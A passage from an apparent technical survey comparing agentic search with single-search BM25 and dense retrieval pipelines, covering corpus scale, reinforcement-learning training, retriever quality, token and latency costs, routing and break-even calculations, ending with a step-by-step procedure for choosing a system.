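Most comparisons use a corpus of fixed size, although company archives keep growing. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, started with 1,144 documents from a fictional company, including all the evidence for 500 questions and a set of misleading documents. They added unrelated documents in steps until the corpus reached 511,959. The questions and evidence stayed the same, so only the difficulty of finding the evidence changed.

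The agent worked like a coding assistant. It could list folders, search for an exact string and read files, with up to 80 model calls per question, but it had no ranked search. The pipelines searched once and read the top five passages. All the systems used the same 27-billion-parameter model, and the score combines the correctness and completeness of the answer:

| Documents | BM25 pipeline | Dense pipeline | Agent with files |
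|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

The agent's small initial lead over BM25 is within the margin of error. BM25 matched the agent at about 10 million tokens of text and was nearly 20 points ahead at full size. At that size, 31% of the agent's attempts ran out of calls, but its accuracy also fell on the attempts that finished.

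This does not mean that model-controlled search stops working on large corpora. Wang and colleagues took 150 of the questions and gave the same agent BM25 search instead of the file tools. They made its first query the user's question, so it started with the same five passages as the pipeline.

| System | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Found a relevant document, 511,959 documents |
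|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 pipeline | 81.3 | 54.8 | 71.6% |
| Agent with files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 39.0% |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 78.0% |

On the full corpus, the agent with BM25 beat the pipeline by 14.6 points and beat the agent with files by 32.5. The last column accounts for most of the difference. The agent with files found a relevant document for only 39% of the questions, but when it did, it averaged 85.9, compared with 73.8 for the pipeline. It read evidence well but was bad at finding it, so the agent is most useful after an index has ranked the whole corpus.

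The harness also made a large difference. With the same model, files and 150 questions, the score at the smallest size was 86.3 in Wang and colleagues' own harness, 82.3 in Pi-Agent and 43.9 in OpenAI's Codex. A developer who tried only Codex might therefore underestimate how well agents can work.

BM25's lead over dense retrieval may not carry over to other collections. The questions contain exact company terms. The misleading documents are similar in meaning to the right ones but have the wrong date, version or decision, which hurts a retriever that matches meaning. Rewording the questions lowered BM25's score at the smallest size to 63.9, still above dense retrieval's 51.8. The dense retriever was also small, with 0.6 billion parameters.

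### What training adds

None of the agents in these two sections were trained to search. Kalyan and Andrews (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, used five years of Singapore court judgments to measure the effect of such training. They collected example queries from practising lawyers, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions in the same style, and kept 2,300 after filtering. The agents could search by keyword or by meaning and open any section of a judgment. The baseline searched once, using both methods together, and had no reranker.

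| System | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| One search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 1.0 |
| Agent, Qwen3-14B, untrained | 53% | 3.7 |
| Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 3.4 |
| Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 5.3 |
| Agent, OpenAI o3 | 81% | 7.1 |
| Agent, Qwen3-14B, trained | 85% | 6.2 |

Two pairs of rows in the table show the separate effects of letting a model control its own search and of training it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 45 points when it could run its own searches and open documents. Qwen3-14B, which had the same tools before and after training, gained 32 points from reinforcement learning. That gain put the 14-billion-parameter model ahead of much larger commercial models, though those models date from 2025 and newer ones would probably do better.

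The trained model's lead over the commercial models may also come partly from the training setup. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and scored the answers during training, so the trained model, unlike the commercial models, was trained on this style of question and on what this one judge accepts. The same doubt applies to the comparison with the untrained Qwen3-14B, but a gain of 32 points is too large to come only from learning what the judge accepts.

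Kalyan and Andrews also forced the models to answer after a set number of turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the trained model below five turns, but the trained model pulled ahead with more. The untrained Qwen3-14B stopped improving after six turns. Training had taught the model to make good use of a long search. A version trained with a two-turn limit learned almost nothing, because it had too few successes for GRPO to reinforce.

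Reinforcement learning adds less when the model can already search well. In *REDSearcher*, an agent already trained by imitation scored 39.4% on BrowseComp. Reinforcement learning raised this to 42.1% and reduced the average number of tool calls from 100.6 to 90.1.

Search training can also fail to transfer to harder questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* compared a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model with Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size without that training. With a dense retriever, both answered 10.4% of questions correctly. With BM25, Search-R1 scored 3.9% and Qwen3-32B 3.5%. The Search-R1 model probably started from an older version of Qwen, so training may have helped it more than this comparison shows. But it averaged fewer than two searches per question, which was enough for the Wikipedia questions it had trained on and far too few for these. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged more than 20.

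### A better retriever for the same agent

*BrowseComp-Plus* also ran the same agents with two retrievers: BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever with 8 billion parameters. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense | Searches, BM25 | Searches, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
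| gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1, 32 billion | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The better retriever raised accuracy by about 14 points for each of the three strongest agents and by about 21 for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Most of the agents also needed one to two fewer searches per question, because they found useful documents sooner. For GPT-4.1, the better retriever added more than twice as many points as reinforcement learning typically adds for a well-trained agent on BrowseComp.

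In the same experiment, a single search with the whole question as the query found 1.2% of the needed documents in BM25's top five results and 14.5% in the dense retriever's. Searching repeatedly, GPT-5 found 61.7% with BM25 and 79.0% with the dense retriever. Part of the gain came from retrieving more documents, since 23 searches can return about 116. But the dense retriever's top 100 results for one query contained only 47.7% of the needed documents. GPT-5 found more than that with BM25, the worse retriever, and a similar number of documents because it could rewrite its queries as it learned more.

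Even the best agent was limited by the documents it found. When GPT-4.1 received all the needed documents in its prompt, it answered 93.5% of questions correctly. Letting it open full documents, instead of reading only their first 512 tokens, raised its accuracy with the dense retriever from 35.4% to 43.6%.

The wording of the questions accounts for much of the apparent conflict between these results and *BM25 Wins at Scale*. Company questions often include the exact name of a project or product, while BrowseComp questions deliberately hide the names. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model that lost to BM25 on company documents beat it on BrowseComp-Plus, with 6.2% of the evidence in its top five results. A larger corpus does favour BM25. When the BrowseComp-Plus team added more than nine million unrelated documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 and fell from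 10.4% to 7.1% with the dense retriever, though the dense retriever still led.

### Which questions and corpora suit each approach

A pipeline is hard to beat when one search can find the answer. In Wang and colleagues' test with 42,587 documents, the BM25 pipeline was best or tied for best on five of the ten question types. On single-fact tests, Search-R1's small lead over a single search may come entirely from better answering rather than better searching. If the right document is among the results but not near the top, a reranker helps more reliably than a second search by an untrained agent.

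Agents are more accurate than hand-built pipelines on questions like the Burma question, where the first result supplies the words for the next query. They also do well when the answer is in a very long document. FinanceBench has 150 questions about company filings that average 143 pages. The Microsoft agent answered 92% correctly, compared with 24% for a traditional pipeline and 94% for GPT-5-mini with the right pages in its prompt. An earlier agent that used only keyword tools scored 33%, so controlling the search was not enough without good tools and a capable model.

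Agents have had mixed results on questions that need many documents. On questions that test whether an answer is complete, Wang and colleagues' agent with files scored 56, compared with 27 for the BM25 pipeline. The Microsoft agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 7.1% on BRIGHT's questions about the programming language Pony. The low score is partly due to the measure, because these questions have 6.9 relevant documents on average and one top result can cover only about 14% of them. But Suresh and colleagues also saw the agent read a few promising documents closely when it should have looked more widely.

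Corpus size matters more for choosing an agent's tools than for choosing between an agent and a pipeline. An agent can work directly on files in a collection of a few thousand documents. Beyond about 10 million tokens, it needs a ranked index. With such an index, the agent beat the pipeline even on half a million documents.

Pipelines handle unanswerable questions better. When the passages do not contain the answer, a model that searches once usually declines to answer, while Wang and colleagues' agent sometimes kept searching and gave an answer the documents did not support. Training can discourage this. Kalyan and Andrews scored correct answers from 1 to 2, "I don't know" from 0 to 1, and wrong answers from −1 to 0, so that their model would gain more by admitting failure than by guessing wrong.

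## Cost compared with hand-built pipelines, and how to choose

A pipeline that searches once usually runs the language model once, to write the answer. An agent runs the model again after every search, and each run processes everything gathered so far. Better accuracy on hard questions therefore requires more money and time. In the studies below, agents used from about 2 to more than 150 times as many tokens as pipelines.

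### Where the cost comes from

Suppose the instructions and the question take up p tokens, each search returns a tokens of passages, and the agent searches n times before it answers. It runs the model n + 1 times. Leaving out the model's own writing, the total amount of text it processes is

(n + 1) · p + a · n(n + 1) / 2

If p and a are both 500, a pipeline with one search processes 1,000 tokens to answer the Burma question. An agent that searches three times processes 5,000, and one that searches 20 times processes 115,500, because the second term grows with the square of the number of searches. The model also writes reasoning and queries along the way, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic retrieval, calls "token amplification".

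Cost grows more slowly than the token count because many providers store the work a model has done on a text and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 20-search attempt costs as much as 21,000 new tokens. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) compares three agents that use the same model to look for training datasets. Over 200 requests, the most tightly structured agent used 12.3 million tokens and cost $19.86. Two general coding agents used 9 and 23 times as many tokens (111.4 million and 280.9 million) but cost only 2.5 and 5.7 times as much ($48.78 and $112.40). An agent that discards old passages loses some of this discount, because the provider has to process everything after the change again.

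Search fees are an additional cost. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) uses an example price of $1 per 1,000 requests, which comes to 10 cents for an attempt with 100 searches. Sun and colleagues assumed a higher price for Google results, which would bring the fees for the same attempt to 92 cents. Reusing stored results for repeated queries removed 13% to 19% of the requests in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, but agents there attempted the same questions several times, so a live service would probably save less.

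An agent also takes longer, because it must wait for earlier results before writing a query that depends on them. Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, timed an agent built at Nvidia on a test of searching company documents. The agent took 107 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single dense search. Neither time includes writing an answer. The agent made 9.2 searches per question with Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.4 with the open model gpt-oss-120B, but processed about 760,000 input tokens with either model, so the number of searches alone does not predict the cost.

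Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones, so a developer who averages only the finished attempts can underestimate the bill. *BLAgent* (2026) reports a cost of $0.09 per bug, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for an agent that locates software bugs within a fixed number of steps. LocAgent, a more open-ended agent using the same model, cost $0.89 per bug on the attempts it completed. It used up its $300 budget after 182 attempts, an average of $1.65 each including the 24 it didn't finish.

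### How much more agents use

The table compares total tokens per question, counting what the model reads and writes. The figures from Ferrazzi and colleagues are for the largest model they tested, with 32 billion parameters.

| Test | Pipeline | Agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance questions (Ferrazzi and colleagues) | 3.4K | 6.6K | 1.9 |
| English grammar forum (Ferrazzi and colleagues) | 2.0K | 5.0K | 2.5 |
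| BRIGHT (Suresh and colleagues) | 20.4K | 52.3K | 2.6 |
| FinanceBench (Suresh and colleagues) | 14.7K | 114.8K | 7.8 |
| 511,959 company documents, agent with BM25 (Wang and colleagues) | 5.8K | 101K | 17 |
| 511,959 company documents, agent with files (Wang and colleagues) | 5.8K | 895K | 154 |

Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that agents cost up to 3.6 times as much as pipelines, but that figure is the average ratio of input tokens on the grammar forum. On the same test, the agent used only 1.8 times as many output tokens, which providers usually price higher, so the difference in money would be smaller. The agent could take at most three turns and rarely searched twice, so these ratios are close to the minimum for an agent. The pipeline was not especially fast, since it spent almost half its time rewriting the query.

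Suresh and colleagues found that the ratio on BRIGHT ranged from 2.1 for biology and economics to 3.5 for programming questions from Stack Overflow. It was much higher on FinanceBench because the agent had to work through long filings.

The last two rows, from *BM25 Wins at Scale* by Wang and colleagues, show how much the search tool matters. Both agents used the same model, but the file agent, which had no ranked index, averaged 36 model calls per question, while the BM25 agent averaged fewer than six and was more accurate. As the corpus grew from 1,144 to 21,614 documents, the file agent's token use rose from 226K to 343K per question, but the pipeline's barely changed.

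Pipelines can use many tokens too if they need an elaborate index. Wang and colleagues also tested pipelines that first have a language model extract a graph of people, things and relations from every document. They estimate that the one using the fewest tokens would need 2.9 billion to index the full corpus. The agent with BM25 could answer about 29,000 questions with the same number of tokens. At 131,876 documents, the largest size it completed, that pipeline scored 41.0, compared with 55.2 for plain BM25.

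A better retriever can be a cheaper improvement than an agent. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues compared the two on ranking quality, scored out of 100:

| System | Company documents | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| One search, small embedding model | 55.8 | 19.6 |
| Agent (gpt-oss-120B), small embedding model | 62.4 | 33.9 |
| One search, stronger embedding model | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Agent (gpt-oss-120B), stronger embedding model | 66.4 | 41.3 |

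On both tests, one search with the stronger embedding model beat an agent with the weaker one, in a fraction of the time. Using an agent with the stronger model raised the score by another two to three points, and by more when Claude Opus 4.5 ran the agent.

### Spending a limited budget

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, tested which features of an agent are worth paying for. They ran six untrained models on three question sets with a limit on searches and on the tokens each model could write. The harness told the model how much of each budget remained and removed the search tool once the searches ran out. These are the average accuracies of the six models:

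| Searches allowed | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 56.1% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 71.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 75.1% | 28.5% |
| Unlimited | 76.6% | 74.9% | 34.4% |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that gains level off after about three searches, but the averages clearly support this only on HotpotQA. On the other two datasets, removing the limit added another 4.5 and 5.9 points. A cap of three is therefore a sensible starting point, but it may be too low for some questions.

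On HotpotQA, they also measured each feature separately against plain BM25. On average, hybrid search raised accuracy by 6.4 points, hybrid search with a reranker by 9.3, and having the model write a plan first by 5.7. None of these features added more than about a point for o4-mini, the strongest model, which already plans its work before answering.

The limit on output mattered mainly on HotpotQA, where raising it from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens increased average accuracy from 43.6% to 71.3% across the five models tested this way. The same change made almost no difference on TriviaQA. The study recommends adding a few more searches first, then improving retrieval, and finally allowing longer answers. It did not test a hand-built pipeline, so it helps with configuring an agent but not with deciding whether to use one.

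### Cheaper and faster agents

One way to cut costs is to delegate search to a small model trained for it, such as Chroma's Context-1. Training raised its tool calls from about 10 to about 13 per task, but it made them in fewer turns, which reduced waiting time. It generates 400 to 500 tokens per second on a high-end processor, which Chroma says is up to ten times the speed of the leading commercial models.

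Each score below is the share of tasks in which the agent returned a document containing the answer. The first three columns come from Chroma's own tests.

| Model | Web | Finance | Email | BrowseComp-Plus | Seal-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, before training | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Context-1, one run | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Context-1, four runs merged | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
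| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

A single run of Context-1 usually did worse than the commercial models, but four merged runs roughly matched them, and Chroma reports that four runs still cost less than one run of a larger model. The comparison somewhat favours Context-1 because the other models had to work within its small context window, which they were not trained for. Another model also has to read the documents Context-1 finds and write the answer, which adds to the cost.

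Running searches in parallel saves time even when it doesn't reduce their number. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that the software company Cognition trained to find relevant code. Each can make eight tool calls at once and has at most four turns, the last for the answer. Going from four to eight searches per turn cut the number of turns from six to four with no loss of performance. Pan and colleagues report that, on Cognition's own test set, the models find code as well as the leading coding models do, in about a tenth of the time.

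Parallel calls are useful only if they differ. During training, small models quickly learned to make the maximum number of calls by repeating the same ones, so Pan and colleagues had to adjust the training to discourage this. Parallel calls can help untrained models too. When Suresh and colleagues let their agent send several queries in one call, its average number of tool calls fell from 6.79 to 4.79, with about the same recall.

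A third method has the model write search programs, like those of Kim and colleagues, so that it rereads less text. In *OpenSAC*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex a Python library for this and compared it with Codex's built-in web search, using the same model. The WideSearch score measures how many rows of the requested table are right.

| Test and search method | Score | Time per task | Model cost per task |
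|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, built-in search | 82.3% | 473 seconds | $0.143 |
| BrowseComp, OpenSAC | 85.2% | 330 seconds | $0.091 |
| WideSearch, built-in search | 60.6% | 767 seconds | $0.186 |
| WideSearch, OpenSAC | 59.8% | 540 seconds | $0.163 |

OpenSAC cut the time by about 30% on both tests. The change in accuracy is too small to draw much of a conclusion from, since on BrowseComp OpenSAC solved 14 questions that the built-in search missed and missed nine that the built-in search solved. The two setups used different search services, which may explain part of the saving. The costs leave out search fees. At the price Sun and colleagues assumed, ten searches would double the cost of an OpenSAC run on BrowseComp.

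Training can also penalise needless searches, which lowers cost without changing the tools.

### Sending easy questions to a pipeline

Many questions need only one search, or none. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model to sort questions into three groups before any search. The system answers the first group from memory, the second after one search, and the third with a loop of searches.

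The training labels were produced automatically by trying all three methods on each question and recording the simplest one that gave the right answer. If all three failed, the label depended on which dataset the question came from, so a HotpotQA question was labeled as needing several searches. As with SAAS, a lucky guess can give a question the wrong label.

The three routes took 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds per question, and the classifier sent them 9%, 53% and 38% of the questions, respectively. The average is about 12 seconds per question, less than half the time of using the loop for everything.

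The BRIGHT figures can show what routing would save in tokens. If 60% of questions go to a single search and 40% to the agent, the average is

0.6 · 20.4K + 0.4 · 52.3K = 33.2K tokens

which is 37% less than sending everything to the agent. The real saving would probably be smaller, because an agent tends to stop early on easy questions, so those questions cost it less than the average of 52.3K. BRIGHT itself is also too hard for this split, since a single search rarely ranked the right page first.

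A router that is a language model also uses tokens. In *MemMachine* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI assistants, the routing call used about 1,244 tokens, and answering a multi-hop question took about 5,732 in total. Adding 1,244 tokens to the example raises the average to 34.4K.

Routing errors affect accuracy more than cost. Suppose 60% of questions are easy and the router misjudges one in ten of each kind. The agent then gets 42% of the questions, and the average rises by only about 600 tokens. But 4% of all questions are hard but get a single search. If the agent would answer 80% of these correctly and the pipeline answers 40%, overall accuracy falls by 1.6 points. These mistakes are difficult to notice because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a developer can tell whether a routing decision was wrong only by running the other route.

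Another option is to try the pipeline first and call the agent only when the pipeline fails. With the same split, every question uses 20.4K tokens and 40% use another 52.3K, an average of 41.3K. This saves less, but the system retrieves evidence before deciding whether to call the agent. The agent can also start from the passages the pipeline found, as the Nvidia agent does, so the first search isn't wasted. A pipeline's refusal to answer is a useful sign that it has failed, but relying on refusals would miss confident wrong answers and lucky guesses.

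### When training pays for itself

Training a search agent has a high upfront cost. Context-1 made roughly 235,000 attempts before its training levelled off. Glasseek, another agent of modest size, took about 1,776 GPU-hours to train, which would cost about $5,300 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Writing questions, recording a teacher model, running failed experiments and paying staff could easily cost more than the computing.

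Building a pipeline is now cheap by comparison. In *AutoRAGBench* (2026), AI agents build retrieval pipelines for nine question-answering tasks. Running the agents on all nine tasks cost from about $6 to $487, depending on the model, so even the most expensive model averaged about $54 per task. Human testing and maintenance would add to that.

Suppose that training costs $80,000 in total and that a developer is choosing between three systems, with these invented figures:

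| | Pipeline | Large model as a prompted agent | Small trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | Negligible | Negligible | $80,000 |
| Cost per question | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.02 |
| Correct answers | 60% | 80% | 80% |

Let V be the value of a correct answer. The prompted agent beats the pipeline if 0.20 · V is more than the extra $0.09, so if V is more than $0.45. The trained agent saves $0.08 per question compared with the prompted one, so it needs

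80,000 / 0.08 = 1,000,000 questions

to recover the cost of training. At 20,000 questions a day that takes 50 days, and at 1,000 a day almost three years.

If a correct answer is worth only $0.20, the pipeline is the better of the two systems without training. Compared with the pipeline, the trained agent's higher accuracy is worth $0.04 per question, but the agent costs $0.01 more to run. At a net gain of $0.03 per question, it takes about 2.7 million questions to recover the cost of training.

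Falling large-model prices can keep a developer from ever breaking even. Suppose the service gets 1,000 questions a day, the large model's price halves every year, and the small agent's cost stays the same. The saving is about $29,200 in the first year, $11,000 in the second and $1,800 in the third. After that the large model is cheaper, and the developer has recovered only about half of the $80,000. Better training may still be worth paying for if it makes the agent more accurate than any model available to buy, as in the study of Singapore court judgments.

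Using an existing search model can avoid most of the initial cost. Chroma has released Context-1's weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so a developer can test it on their own documents before paying to train another.

### A decision procedure

1. Collect about 200 real questions with checked answers, and run a single hybrid search with a reranker on them. Record the accuracy, the time, and the full cost per question.

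2. Read the failures. If the right passage was in the corpus but ranked too low, try a stronger embedding model or reranker first. If the passage was in the prompt and the model misread it, change the model that writes the answer, because more searching won't help.

3. If many failures need a fact from one document to find the next, or an answer buried in a long file, try an untrained agent with a strong model. Give it a ranked index, a way to open documents, and permission to send several queries at once. Start with a limit of three searches and raise it only if accuracy improves enough to justify the cost.

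4. Divide the agent's extra cost per question by its gain in accuracy to get the price of each additional correct answer. Include failed attempts and search fees. On FinanceBench, the agent used about 100,000 more tokens per question than a single search and answered 68 points more of the questions correctly than a traditional pipeline. If the two baselines used similar amounts of text, that is about 150,000 tokens per additional correct answer. For Wang and colleagues' agent with BM25, the figure is about 650,000. If a correct answer is worth less than that, keep the pipeline.

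5. Compare the agent's time with how long users will wait. Someone who wants a research report may accept several minutes, but a customer-service chat can't. If the agent is too slow, try parallel searches, a faster small model, or search programs.

6. If only some questions need the agent, send the rest to the pipeline. Regularly run a random sample of those through the agent as well, to measure how many hard questions the router misses.

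7. Consider training only after these steps, when the expected number of questions is well above the break-even point or when no available model is accurate enough. Test existing open search models first, and repeat the break-even calculation with current prices before each new training run.
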